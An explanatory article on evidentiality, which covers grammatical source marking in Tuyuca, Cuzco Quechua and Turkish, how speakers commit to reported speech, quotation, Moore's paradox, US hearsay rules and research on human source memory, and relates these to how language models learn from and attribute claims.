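# Evidentiality and source attribution in language models

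## What is evidentiality?

Evidentiality is the grammatical marking of the source of a speaker's information. A form that marks it, usually a suffix or a particle, is called an evidential. In Tuyuca, a language of Colombia and Brazil, a speaker who says "it rained" has to choose a verb ending that shows whether they saw the rain, heard it, inferred it from the puddles or learned of it from somebody else. English has no such endings, and its speakers can choose whether to add a phrase such as "I saw it" or "my neighbour told me".

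Evidentiality is relevant to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn from text in which people assert things, quote each other, guess and pass on rumours. A model that didn't distinguish between these could repeat a rumour with as little qualification as a measurement.

*Semantics and Pragmatics of Evidentials in Cuzco Quechua* (Faller, 2002) defines evidentiality as the grammatical encoding of a speaker's grounds for making a speech act. When the speech act is an assertion, in which the speaker vouches for the truth of what they say, those grounds amount to the source of the information. Faller also relies, with some reservations, on criteria that the linguist Anderson proposed in 1986. Under these criteria, an evidential shows the speaker's justification for a factual claim, does so as its basic meaning and not just by suggestion, and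 is added to the claim rather than being the claim itself. The English sentence "I see that it is raining" fails the last criterion because its main statement is about seeing. The anthropologist Franz Boas described the marking of information source in Kwakiutl early in the twentieth century, and the linguist Roman Jakobson later made the terminology standard.

### Types of evidence

The same few sources of evidence recur across languages. Willett (1988) surveyed 38 languages and divided evidence into direct and indirect. Direct evidence comes through the speaker's own senses. Indirect evidence is either a report or an inference. A report may be secondhand, thirdhand or folklore, and an inference may start from visible results, such as puddles after rain, or from reasoning alone. Most later work keeps the categories direct, inferential and reportative. A reportative, also called a hearsay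 marker, marks a claim the speaker learned from someone else.

Aikhenvald (2023), in *Speaking about knowledge*, calls Willett's approach flawed and sets out six recurrent meanings instead:

- sight
- hearing, often extended to smell, taste and touch
- inference from visible or tangible evidence
- assumption from reasoning, without such evidence
- a report, with no reference to who made it
- a quotation, with an overt reference to the source

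The last two are distinct. An ordinary reportative marks that somebody said something but doesn't identify who said it.

Willett's tree does not fit every language. In Kashaya, a language of northern California, a person who walks into a house and smells fresh bread uses the inferential form to say that someone has baked, even though smell is a sense. Other languages mark only whether information was reported, so they group seeing with reasoning. Faller therefore treats personal evidence as a scale that runs from sight through hearing and smell to pure reasoning, with inference increasing along it. The three headings still work well as names for kinds of evidence, even though some languages draw the boundaries elsewhere.

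### Turkish, Quechua and Tuyuca

Turkish contrasts two past-tense suffixes, -DI and -mIş (the capitals stand for sounds that vary with their neighbours). *Ahmet geldi* and *Ahmet gelmiş* both mean "Ahmet came". A speaker might use the second after seeing Ahmet's coat in the front hall but not Ahmet himself, or after being told that he came. The listener has to work out from the situation whether the speaker inferred the arrival or heard about it.

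In *Turkic indirectivity*, Johanson argues that a speaker using the Turkish suffix -mIş presents an event as something that has reached somebody's mind, through hearsay, inference or perception. The gloss "I did not witness this" is too narrow, because a diner can use -mIş about food they are tasting at that moment (*yemek güzel olmuş*, roughly "the food has turned out delicious").

Cuzco Quechua, spoken in Peru, has three enclitics, small elements that attach to the end of a word. Faller illustrates them with one sentence about rain:

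- *Para-sha-n-mi*: it is raining, and the speaker sees it.
- *Para-sha-n-si*: it is raining, and someone told the speaker so.
- *Para-sha-n-chá*: it may or must be raining, and the speaker is conjecturing.

These glosses hold for rain, but -mi has a wider meaning than "I saw it". Faller analyses it as a claim to have the best possible grounds for the kind of fact in question. A speaker who uses -mi in "Pilar ate bread" must have seen her eat it, because anyone present could have. A speaker in Cuzco can use -mi in "she travelled to Lima", said about their sister, if the sister told them so. A speaker can use it in "there are elephants in Africa" after learning this at school, provided that they understand the subject properly. Someone who has only heard the sentence, and does not know that Africa is a continent, would use -si.

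Speakers use the reportative -si for anything they have heard from others, from a friend's remark to the radio news, and in folktales it appears in almost every sentence. It doesn't indicate whether the speaker believes the report. In Faller's analysis, the speaker presents the content without asserting it, and so is free to reject it. The conjectural -chá marks anything from a bare guess to a confident deduction, such as concluding that Pilar is at school because her school bag and uniform are gone and she is normally there at that hour. Speakers may also leave out all three enclitics. The sentence then suggests the same grounds as -mi, unless the talk around it is all hearsay.

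Tuyuca has a larger set of evidential endings, which also show tense and agree with the subject. LibreTexts' *Some common types of evidential systems* explains that every finite clause needs one. The standard examples come from the linguist Barnes, who described the language in 1984, when about 700 people spoke it. Each example adds a different ending to *díiga apé-*, "he played soccer".

| Ending | Name | The speaker's grounds |
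|---|---|---|
| -wi | Visual | Saw him play |
| -ti | Nonvisual | Heard him and the game, but saw neither |
| -yi | Apparent | Saw his distinctive shoe print on the field |
| -yigi | Secondhand | Got the information from someone else |
| -hĩyi | Assumed | Finds it reasonable to suppose that he played |

A speaker often has more than one source for the same event, and Barnes found a regular order of preference: Visual, Nonvisual, Apparent, Secondhand, Assumed. In one of Barnes's cases, a man heard that María, a woman in another town, had died. He later visited her family there and saw her grave. From then on he used the Visual, in a construction that describes the result of an event, because he had seen evidence of her death himself.

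In another of these examples, a speaker bases an assumption on a report. The speaker says "she is in Bogotá" of a woman who left last week and said she was going there. The speaker uses the Assumed because nobody has told them where she is today. A single ending cannot show both steps, so a listener who hears only the Assumed does not learn that the assumption is based on a report.

### What English does instead

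According to Aikhenvald, linguists have described evidentials in more than a quarter of the world's languages, mostly in the Americas, Asia, Africa and parts of New Guinea, with a few in Europe. Aikhenvald and LaPolla (2007) wrote in *New perspectives on evidentials* that about a quarter of languages require every sentence to specify its type of source. These claims are not quite equivalent, because some languages, such as Cuzco Quechua, have evidentials but let speakers omit them.

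The other languages indicate the source of information with vocabulary. English has adverbs ("reportedly", "apparently"), verbs of perception and speech ("I saw", "she told me") and phrases such as "according to the police". Toivonen (2017), in *Evidentiality*, adds "looks like" and "seems like", in English and in Swedish. Some languages use another part of the grammar. French newspapers, for example, use the conditional for claims they have from others and do not vouch for. Such usages can become grammatical markers of source. In many varieties of South American Spanish, the phrase *diz que*, from a verb of saying, is becoming a reportative.

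Words that give a source behave differently from evidential endings under negation. "I was not told that it rained" denies that someone told the speaker it rained. A Quechua sentence with -si and a negative can only mean that someone told the speaker it did not rain, because the negative never applies to the evidential. In English, the source is often part of what the sentence claims, and a listener can dispute it like any other part.

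English phrases have an advantage over most evidentials because they can name the source. Cuzco Quechua would mark both "according to the police" and "according to my cousin" with the same reportative, and the speaker would have to add words to name the source. The disadvantage of English is that a writer can leave out any indication of the source, so the reader has only the sentence itself to judge by.

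### Source and certainty

Evidentiality marks the source of a claim, while epistemic modality marks how probable the speaker takes the claim to be, as with "probably" or "might". A list of sources that runs from sight down to assumption is not necessarily a ranking of confidence, since people are often sure of what a good doctor has told them and unsure of what they glimpsed in the dark.

Aikhenvald holds that evidentiality has no direct connection with truth or reliability, and points out that speakers can lie by choosing the wrong marker. Someone who uses a visual ending for rain they were only told about may be right about the rain but still deceive the listener about how they know. According to the linguist Oswalt, Kashaya speakers present claims as certain and true whichever evidential they use, including the one for hearsay.

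One argument for a closer tie between evidentiality and certainty is that Quechua speakers who doubt their own eyes, at a magician's show for instance, will not use the enclitic -mi. This led some linguists to analyse -mi as a marker of certainty. Faller argues that such speakers would not assert the sentence at all, with or without -mi, so the certainty comes from the assertion rather than the enclitic. That explanation does not extend to -chá, which marks a claim as the speaker's own reasoning and so presents it as less than an established fact. Faller accepts that -chá is both an evidential and a marker of possibility.

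In *Analyzing ʔayʔaǰuθəm evidentials*, Huijsmans (2021) argues that a reportative and an inferential in this Salish language each make a strong modal claim as part of their meaning, so the overlap with modality there extends beyond inference.

Much of the dispute is about the difference between what a form means and what listeners infer from it. Hearsay is often weaker evidence than sight, so a listener who hears a reportative may think the speaker has doubts even if the form doesn't encode any. The usual test is whether the speaker can cancel that suggestion without contradiction ("they say it rained, and I am sure it did"). The test can be hard to apply because the same form often marks both source and confidence, and a speaker's source does affect their confidence. Evidence from Quechua and Salish suggests that languages differ in whether source markers encode confidence, so the degree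 of confidence a marker expresses can't be inferred without examining the language concerned.

The Turkish suffix -DI is the best-known test case. De Haan's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, a chapter of a world atlas of grammatical features, classes it as the form for events the speaker witnessed. *The acquisition of evidentiality in Turkish*, a study of children aged five to seven, also treats it as encoding direct experience. Johanson calls the claim that it consistently signals direct experience "clearly fallacious". On this view, -DI is just a past tense, and only -mIş has evidential meaning. Şener (2011), in *Semantics and Pragmatics of Evidentials in Turkish*, instead analyzes the suffixes as tense or aspect plus a component related to the speaker's knowledge.

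Historical events are hard for the first camp to explain, because Turkish speakers relate them with -DI despite not having witnessed them. *-DI Morpheme in terms of Evidentiality* reports that speakers also use -DI for things they know indirectly but feel confident about from habit and experience. Meriçli's explanation, in *Indirect Evidence in Denotation & Discourse*, is that the suffix -mIş marks evidence that is "at best second-best", given what people generally know about the world. No one alive can have better evidence of a medieval battle than the historical record, so the record does not count as second-best and speakers normally don't use -mIş. This idea is close to Faller's "best possible grounds" for -mi.

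*Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026), which tested people and language models on the two suffixes, describes the view that -DI does not encode directness and that listeners infer it in typical contexts. A listener can reason that a speaker with only hearsay would have chosen -mIş. This seems the better account of the historical uses. It also implies, beyond Turkish too, that using a sentence without a source marker does not amount to claiming to have witnessed the event. Most English sentences have no such marker, and they may rest on something the speaker saw, read in a textbook or confidently assumes out of habit.

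### What a language model learns from

A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. Its first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be a piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the weights so as to reduce

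−log *p*(next word | preceding words),

averaged over an enormous collection of text by many authors. The quantity is small when the model gave a high probability to the word that actually came next. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, or to how an author came to know something. Source can still matter indirectly, because knowing who is writing helps to predict what they will write: an astronomer and an astrologer continue "Mars is" in different ways.

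Developers then finetune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen material, such as good answers to users' questions. This stage turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers in a consistent voice.

A trained model can draw on parametric knowledge and on context. Parametric knowledge is what it can recall from training. Context is the text it receives when it is used, such as the user's question, an attached report or pages from a web search. A model can name the capital of Australia from parametric knowledge, but to say who voted against a motion last night, it needs the minutes in its context. Karakaş and Şimşek connect this distinction with evidentiality. A model's claim may rest on the input, retrieved documents, parametric memory or inference, or it may have no support, and the sentence can look the same in every case.

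Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes a sentence. A probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers to test what information they carry. A common form computes a weighted sum of the activations, *w* · *h* + *b*, and converts the result into a probability. To find out whether a model distinguishes "it rained" from "Maria said that it rained", a researcher could label many sentences of both kinds, train a probe on some of them and test it on the rest. The researcher would need to choose the test sentences carefully, since a probe could succeed merely by detecting the word "said". Even a sound result shows only that the information is present in the activations. Testing whether the model uses it to form an answer requires a separate experiment.

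Researchers can use these tools to ask two questions about a model's claim: who said it, and how did they know? Answering one doesn't answer the other. For example, "According to the mayor, the bridge is unsafe" identifies the source without indicating whether the mayor inspected the bridge, read an engineer's report or guessed. A Tuyuca speaker who makes the same claim with the Secondhand ending shows that it came from someone else, but not who.

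## What does a speaker commit to when reporting someone else's words?

A speaker who says "Ana said the bridge is closed" reports both that Ana said something and what she said about the bridge. The speaker can be certain that Ana said it and have no opinion about whether the bridge is closed. A listener who wants to cross the river mostly cares whether it is closed, and has to work out how far the speaker vouches for that.

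Commitment is public and doesn't depend on the speaker's private beliefs. Someone who lies that the bridge is closed is still committed to that claim, and other people can hold them to it. Faller (2019), in *The discourse commitments of illocutionary reportatives*, argues that a plain assertion commits the speaker both to the truth of the claim and to having adequate evidence for it. A speaker can make one commitment without the other, as in "I have no evidence, but I definitely believe the bridge is closed".

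### Said, claimed and known

Suppose the bridge turns out to be open. Whether the speaker got something wrong depends on the form they chose:

- "The bridge is closed." The speaker was wrong.
- "Ana knows that the bridge is closed." The speaker was wrong here too, because nobody can know something false.
- "Ana said that the bridge is closed." The speaker was right, provided that Ana said so.
- "Ana claims that the bridge is closed." The speaker was right on the same condition, and "claims" often hints at doubt.
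- "Ana said, 'The bridge is closed.'" The speaker was right if Ana used those words, or something close to them.
- "The bridge is closed, Ana says." The speaker offered the closure as news, but on Ana's authority.

In *Observations on Embedding Verbs, Evidentiality, and Presupposition*, Simons (2007) separates two properties that factive verbs like "know" usually have together. "Ana knows that the bridge is closed" entails that the bridge is closed, meaning the sentence can't be true otherwise. A speaker who uses it normally also presupposes the closure, treating it as something everyone in the conversation already accepts. This presupposition usually survives negation, so "Ana doesn't know that the bridge is closed" still suggests that it is. With "manage", the entailment reverses under negation. "Jane managed to leave on time" entails that she left on time, but "Jane didn't manage to leave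 on time" entails that she didn't.

A speaker who says "Ana said that the bridge is closed" does not commit to the bridge being closed. A listener who trusts Ana may still conclude that it is, but that conclusion depends on Ana being reliable and on the speaker having reported her correctly.

### Reports that answer a question

People often report what someone said to answer a question about something else. In one of Simons's examples, someone asks "Who was Louise with last night?" and gets the reply "Henry said that she was with Bill". The embedded clause gives the main point of the reply, and "Henry said" gives the source. If the question is instead "What is bothering Henry?", the main point of the reply "He thinks that Louise was with Bill last night" is Henry's state of mind.

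Simons argues that the verbs have the same grammar and meaning in both uses. The fact that Henry has an opinion doesn't answer a question about Louise, but the listener assumes the speaker is trying to answer it, and so takes what Henry thinks as the proposed answer. "She emailed me that she'd be late" works the same way, although "email" is too recent to have developed a special evidential form.

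Suppose someone explains Louise's absence from meetings by saying "Henry thinks that she's left town". The main point is that Louise has left, and the linguist Hooper concluded in 1975 that speakers assert the embedded clause in such cases. Simons disagrees, based on how listeners can object. A listener who answers "But she hasn't, I saw her yesterday" rejects the explanation without contradicting anything the speaker asserted, while one who answers "No, he doesn't" contradicts the speaker. The speaker has therefore asserted only that Henry thinks Louise has left town. Summarizing the reply as "Louise has left town" turns a suggestion into an assertion.

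Reports can also be nested. In "I hear that Bill says that Peter suspects she's looking for another job", the proposed answer is the innermost clause, "she's looking for another job", and the speaker vouches only for having heard that Bill says this about Peter. A speaker can even report a claim to rule it out. "Henry, falsely, said that she failed calculus" can answer "Which course did Louise fail?" because it eliminates one course.

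Factive verbs can introduce new information in the same way. Asked where Louise went last week, someone might say "Henry discovered that she had a job interview at Princeton". The interview is news to the listener, so the speaker isn't presupposing it. The speaker is still committed to it, though, because "discovered" entails it. In *Focus, Evidentiality and Soft triggers*, Abrusán includes "discover" and "know" among the verbs whose presuppositions are easy to suspend in context. "Henry discovered" and "Henry said" can both identify Henry as the source, but only "discovered" commits the speaker to what follows.

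Putting the reporting phrase at the end, as in "She quit, Sara told me", makes it clearer that the reported claim is the main point. The sentence is a natural answer to "Why isn't she here?" but a strange one to "What did Sara tell you?". *Evidentiality and German Attitude Verbs* treats the verb in this construction as an evidential parenthetical, a side remark about the source. Only some verbs can be used this way. For example, "She quit, Sara doubts" is not possible. Of the English forms, the trailing phrase seems closest to a reportative, since the speaker puts the claim forward and mentions the source in passing.

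### Denying what one has just reported

Speakers of Cuzco Quechua can use the reportative *-si* both for reports they reject and for answers they believe, and an account of the reportative has to explain both uses. One of Faller's speakers uses *-si* to say that some people left the speaker money, then adds that there was none, not even a single sol (Peru's currency). Listeners don't hear this speaker as self-contradictory. In an example of the second use, a woman on a radio programme was asked where her child was. She replied with *-si* that he was in San Salvador, and the conversation moved on.

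Faller starts from the sociologist Erving Goffman's division of the speaker into three roles. The animator produces the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the person whose position they express. One person usually fills all three. In one of Faller's examples, a messenger tells a mother that her missing daughter Martina is with her father. The messenger is both the animator and the author, since the words have to suit the mother. The father is the principal, and nothing indicates whether the messenger believes the message.

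Faller then models a conversation as a record of what each person has vouched for. Let T_A be the set of claims to whose truth A is committed. If A plainly asserts *p*, then *p* goes up for discussion and enters T_A, along with the set of claims for which A has adequate evidence. If the listener B accepts *p*, it enters T_B as well and becomes common ground. When A uses *-si*, *p* also goes up for discussion, but the commitment to its truth belongs to a principal P:

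*p* ∈ T_P, with P ≠ A, and *p* ∈ R_A,

where R_A is the set of claims for which A has a report. Nothing has yet put *p* in T_A, so A can deny *p* without contradiction.

To explain the answer about San Salvador, Faller adds the linguist Walker's Collaborative Principle, which requires people in a conversation to show any mismatch between their commitments as soon as they can. A listener who lets an assertion pass without comment therefore counts as accepting it. Faller applies the same reasoning to a speaker who has introduced someone else's commitment. If the speaker disagrees, they should say so at once, and if they don't say so, they become committed to *p* themselves.

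This later commitment is weaker than that of an ordinary assertion. In a scenario Faller put to Quechua speakers, Marya uses *-si* to tell Pablo that Juan has a tractor. Juan has no tractor, and Pablo accuses Marya of lying. She can defend herself by saying that she was told this too. That defence wouldn't work if she had used *-mi*, which claims the best possible grounds. A speaker who used *-si* knowing that their source was lying, and kept quiet about it, would still be insincere.

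A listener can answer the English "Ana said that the bridge is closed" with "No, she didn't". In Quechua, a listener can answer a *-si* sentence with "No, he is in San Sebastián", but not with "No, no one told you this". Bary and Maier, in *The landscape of speech reporting*, use this difference to classify reports by whether the report is up for discussion and whether its form describes a particular act of speaking.

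### Why only reportatives allow it

AnderBois (2014), in *On the exceptional status of reportative evidentials*, collected examples from more than twenty languages, including Estonian, Tagalog and the Mayan language Chol, in which a speaker uses a reportative evidential to report a claim and then denies that claim. Other evidentials don't allow this kind of denial. For example, a Quechua speaker can't use the conjectural *-chá* to say that the keys may be in the backpack and then add that they aren't there.

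The weakness of reports as evidence doesn't explain why speakers can deny what they report. Conjectures are also weak evidence, but speakers can't deny what they conjecture in the same way. And some reports are strong evidence. If Maribel says she wants to go to São Paulo, her word is better evidence of what she wants than anything an observer could see.

AnderBois argues that a reportative brings another person's point of view into the conversation. On this account, a speaker who uses a direct, inferential or reportative evidential conventionally proposes that the listener treat the claim as true. Conjecturals such as *-chá* need a separate analysis. With a reportative, and enough help from the context, the listener can attribute the proposal to the person who made the report. A similar shift occurs in English when someone says that Joan is hallucinating and thinks her brain chip, which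 she got last month, has a twelve-year guarantee. The listener attributes the claim that she got the chip last month to Joan, although a remark between commas usually expresses the speaker's own view. An inferential or direct evidential refers to the speaker's own reasoning or senses, so the listener has no other point of view to shift to.

Turkish is a good test because *-mIş* covers both reports and inferences. A speaker can use *-mIş* to say "Sinan fell off his bike, but actually nothing like that happened" if someone told them about the fall, but not if they inferred it from seeing Sinan get up beside his bike. A Bulgarian form behaves the same way. AnderBois can explain this with a single meaning for each form, while an account that builds deniability into the reportative's meaning has to treat the form as ambiguous.

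AnderBois also notes that denials usually contain a word such as "really" or "actually", or a phrase such as "I don't believe it", to make the change of viewpoint clear. One study of Dutch found "Anneloes is said to be at home, but she's not" unacceptable, but found the version ending "but I don't believe any of it" acceptable. Faller replies that some languages allow denials without such wording. A sentence in Tojolabal, a Mayan language, roughly means "Then, it is said, they saw a cheese. But it wasn't a cheese". Faller also objects that AnderBois keeps the label "assertion" only by stretching it to cover claims the speaker isn't committed to.

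A third group of linguists analyses some reportatives as modals, like "must". If a reportative meant that the claim must be true given what the speaker knows, a speaker who knew it to be false couldn't use it. In St'át'imcets, a Salish language, speakers rejected a sentence meaning "Reportedly they gave me $200, but they didn't give me anything". This fits the strong modal meaning that Huijsmans finds in the related language ʔayʔaǰuθəm. AnderBois suspects that speakers rejected the sentence because it lacked a word like "actually", and notes that they also seem to reject verbal irony, which also depends on a shift in viewpoint. A modal analysis based only on the content of reports, and not on the speaker's knowledge, would allow speakers to deny the reported claim.

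The Turkish evidence makes AnderBois's account persuasive for forms that cover both report and inference. For Quechua, the bare denials in other languages make Faller's account at least as plausible. Pancheva and Rudin describe an emerging consensus, shared by Faller and AnderBois, that using a reportative does not in itself commit the speaker to the report. What the speaker says next therefore matters to a listener, and adding nothing usually counts as endorsement.

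### Quotation

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates this with "Jim went to Paris", which uses the name to talk about a man, and "'Jim' has three letters", which mentions the name itself. Replacing a mentioned word with a synonym can make a true sentence false. For example, "'Bachelor' has eight letters" is true, but it becomes false if "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor".

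A speaker who quotes someone directly commits to the wording as well as the gist. Indirect quotation ("Ana said that the bridge is closed") lets the speaker rephrase. Mixed quotation combines the two. In "Ana said that the bridge is 'a death trap'", the quoted words are part of what Ana said and also show how she put it. A reader who ignores the quotation marks will attribute that description to the writer. Speech has no obvious equivalent of quotation marks, so listeners must often rely on context or tone of voice.

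Clark and Gerrig (1990), in *Quotations as demonstrations*, argue that quoting is a kind of demonstration, like showing someone a tennis serve. A demonstration depicts only selected features of the original. Shan (2012), in *Metadiscourse as Unquotation*, reproduces a passage in which Alice reports George's question by depicting what he asked and how timidly he asked it. She could leave out his accent, and a listener who understood her wouldn't conclude that he had none. In conversation, direct quotations are often not word for word. A friend who says "and she was like, 'no way'" is conveying a reaction, while a writer who uses quotation marks in a newspaper or court transcript is promising the exact words.

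A quotation may also reproduce words that nobody asserted. If Ana was rehearsing a play when she said "The bridge is closed", a direct quotation of her is accurate but provides no evidence about any bridge. The Quechua reportative is more restrictive. According to Faller, speakers can't use it to pass on what a learner said while practising pronunciation, because the words had no principal (nobody was asserting them).

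### Norms of assertion and Moore's paradox

Philosophers disagree about what a speaker needs in order to assert something properly. Some propose a belief norm, which requires the speaker to believe the claim. Others require knowledge, or evidence that makes the claim reasonable to believe. Someone with only a hunch that the bridge is closed may meet the belief norm but not the others.

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it". The sentence could be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. "It is raining, but you don't believe it" is fine, and so is "It rained yesterday, but I didn't believe it then". Moore argued that a person who asserts something implies that they believe or know it at the time. The speaker of the first sentence therefore implies a belief and then denies having it.

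*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on the paradox, adapts a case in which the oddity disappears. A teacher asks pupils to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". Reading aloud requires Robin only to say what is printed, so the comment is the first thing Robin vouches for. In Goffman's terms, Robin animates the printed sentence without being its principal.

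Not everyone thinks a sincere assertion of this kind must be unreasonable. Zheng and colleagues discuss a person on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results and crossed safely many times, but still expects the glass to give way. The inspection supports saying "The skywalk is safe", and the person may be accurately reporting their state of mind when they add "but I do not believe it is". Under a strict belief norm, they still shouldn't assert that it is safe.

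The ending of Moore's sentence, "but I don't believe it", also provides a simple test of commitment in English. "Ana said that the bridge is closed, but I don't believe it" sounds normal. "Ana knows that the bridge is closed, but I don't believe it" sounds as odd as Moore's original, because a speaker who uses "knows" is already committed to the bridge being closed.

### Hearsay in court

When a witness reports someone else's words, American evidence law distinguishes between whether the words were said and whether they are true. Rule 801 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence defines hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers "to prove the truth of the matter asserted in the statement". Unlike linguists, who call a claim hearsay because of how the speaker learned it, courts decide whether a statement is hearsay based on what a party wants to prove with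 it.

Suppose a driver ignored a barrier and damaged a car on the bridge, and a witness testifies, "Ana told the driver that the bridge was closed." Ana's statement is not hearsay if the insurer offers it to show that the driver was warned, because the warning matters whether or not Ana was right, and the lawyers can question the witness about whether Ana gave it. The statement is hearsay if the insurer offers it to prove that the bridge was closed, because the court would then be relying on Ana's eyesight, memory and honesty, and she isn't there for anyone to cross-examine.

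Rule 802 generally excludes hearsay, but other rules make many exceptions, such as for certain business records. Rule 801 defines some statements as not hearsay, including a party's own statement when the opposing side offers it. A judge who admits Ana's words only as evidence of a warning can instruct the jury not to use them as proof that the bridge was closed. Jurors may not be able to follow this instruction, because they have to remember her claim without letting it influence what they believe about the bridge.

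Each report in a chain needs its own justification. If the witness had heard about Ana's warning from Ben, Rule 805 would require a ground for admitting Ben's statement as well as Ana's. The witness also can't avoid the problem by leaving Ana out and testifying that "the bridge was closed", because Rule 602 requires personal knowledge, and this witness has that only of what Ana said.

The table compares the forms, assuming that nothing else in the conversation changes what they convey.

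| Form | What the speaker commits to | What a careful listener may infer |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge is closed." | The closure, and adequate evidence for it | The speaker believes it, though their source is unknown |
| "Ana knows that the bridge is closed." | The closure, and Ana's knowledge of it | The speaker and Ana both believe it |
| "Ana said that the bridge is closed." | Ana's having said so, in some words | The bridge is probably closed if Ana is reliable; the speaker may or may not agree |
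| "Ana claims that the bridge is closed." | Ana's having asserted it | As with "said", but the speaker may have doubts |
| "Ana said, 'The bridge is closed.'" | Ana's having said it, in roughly or exactly those words | Whether she was asserting it depends on the setting |
| "The bridge is closed, Ana says." | Ana's having said so, with weaker support for the closure | The speaker is offering the closure as news, on Ana's authority |
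| Quechua sentence with *-si* | Having a report that the bridge is closed | The speaker accepts the report unless they promptly reject it |
| Reading "The bridge is closed" aloud from a worksheet | Only that these are the printed words | Nothing about the bridge or the reader's beliefs |

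## Why might keeping track of sources make a speaker more truthful?

A speaker can't name or weigh a source they have forgotten. Someone who remembers hearing that a bridge is closed, but not whether the council or a prankster said so, can only repeat the claim or drop it. Psychologists have studied how people lose track of sources and how this affects their beliefs. Language models face a related problem, because their training text contains claims from millions of authors.

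### How people remember where a claim came from

Source monitoring is how people work out where a memory came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the framework that researchers still use. On this account, people judge a memory's origin afterwards, from what the memory is like, because they don't store a dependable label with it. For example, according to Loterre, a database of scientific terms, people attribute a memory to a real event if it has many details of sight, time, place and feeling, and to imagination if it has more traces of their own thinking.

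People are much more likely to mistake something they imagined for something they saw than the reverse. *Monitoring sources of event memories* (Ünal, Pinto et al., 2016) reviews experiments in which people said they had traced a drawing when they had only imagined doing so, or had seen photographs of scenes they had only read about. In another experiment, people who saw a photograph of oranges on a shop floor were later inclined to say they had also seen a photograph of someone pulling an orange from the bottom of the stack. People therefore tend to remember their evidence as better than it was, and a witness can honestly testify to having seen a knife that they only heard about.

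The sleeper effect is a similar problem with other people's claims. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on topics such as whether anyone could build an atomic submarine. Some students read that the author was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others that the source was the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately afterwards, students with the trusted source were more likely to have moved towards the article's view. Four weeks later most of that difference had gone, because agreement had fallen among those students and risen among the others. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, summarises this as a discount for untrustworthy sources that fades over time.

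The students may still have remembered the source. In 1953, Kelman and Hovland reminded people of the source before a delayed test, and the difference returned. This suggests that people could still recall the source but no longer connected it with the claim. Later researchers often failed to reproduce the sleeper effect. In 1988, Pratkanis and colleagues found that it appeared more consistently when people learned only after reading the message that its source was unreliable.

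The psychologist Daniel Gilbert asked whether people can read a statement without believing it at all. Descartes held that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it, while Spinoza held that understanding a claim involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. Gilbert and colleagues tested this in 1990 by showing people invented definitions, such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, people were interrupted by a tone and had to press a button. Interruptions made them more likely to remember false definitions as true, but not to remember true ones as false. In a 1993 experiment, people read crime reports in which false statements appeared in red. When readers had to do a second task at the same time, they recommended prison terms nearly twice as long if the false statements made the crime sound worse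 rather than milder.

These results favour Spinoza's view, but they may depend on the material. A reader who learns that "a monishna is a star" is false learns almost nothing about monishnas. Hasson and colleagues (2005) used statements that were informative even when false, and interruption no longer made people more likely to believe them. People can probably reject a claim as they read it if the rejection gives them something to remember. A bare "false" or "this source is unreliable" is easier to forget.

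### Does obligatory marking help?

If people often lose track of sources, a grammar that makes them mark the source of every claim might train them to do better. Turkish speakers choose between *-DI* and *-mIş* when they describe past events, while English speakers can leave the source out. In *Does obligatory linguistic marking of source of evidence affect source memory?*, Tosun, Vaid and Geraci (2013) had adults read 30 sentences. Half of the Turkish sentences used *-DI*, which the researchers treated as the firsthand form, and half used *-mIş*. Half of the English sentences used a plain verb ("Mary missed her flight"), and half added a word such as "reportedly" or "allegedly".

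The readers thought the experiment was about comprehension. After five minutes they took a surprise memory test that mixed the old sentences with 30 new ones. They saw each sentence in both forms and had to decide whether they had read it before and, if so, in which form. The table gives the percentage of old sentences for which readers chose the correct form, counting only those they said they had seen. The last two rows come from a second experiment, in which the same 27 bilinguals took the test in both languages.

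| Readers | Firsthand sentences | Non-firsthand sentences |
|---|---|---|
| English monolinguals, in English | 62% | 66% |
| Turkish monolinguals, in Turkish | 65% | 42% |
| Turkish–English bilinguals, in Turkish | 67% | 40% |
| Second group of bilinguals, in Turkish | 65% | 42% |
| Second group of bilinguals, in English | 64% | 68% |

Turkish readers did no better than English readers on firsthand sentences and much worse on non-firsthand ones. Turkish monolinguals hardly distinguished the two forms, choosing the firsthand form for 65% of the firsthand sentences and 58% of the non-firsthand ones. English monolinguals chose it for 62% and 34%.

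Tosun and colleagues had expected that obligatory marking might improve memory for sources in general. They concluded instead that Turkish speakers discount secondhand claims, pay less attention to them and so remember them less well. Some results from the second experiment fit this explanation. Bilinguals who took the Turkish test second, and so expected it, did better on firsthand sentences than those who took it first (72% against 57%), but no better on non-firsthand ones (37% against 48%). Karakaş and Şimşek found that Turkish speakers choose *-mIş* more often for reports from sources they distrust, which also fits the explanation.

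A simpler explanation is that the Turkish test was harder. Ünal and colleagues point out that English readers only had to remember whether a sentence contained an extra adverb, while Turkish readers had to remember which of two short suffixes it had. Tosun and colleagues had already argued that if the English adverbs were simply easier to notice, English readers should have remembered sentences with "reportedly" better than plain ones. They did, but only slightly in the first experiment and by a wider margin in part of the second. The test also measured memory for wording, and for somebody else's evidence rather than the reader's own.

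Ünal and colleagues avoided these problems by using events instead of sentences. Turkish and English speakers either saw an event happen or saw only its results, and later had to say which. Both groups often reported seeing events they had only inferred, especially when the results made it clear what had happened. They made these errors at equivalent rates.

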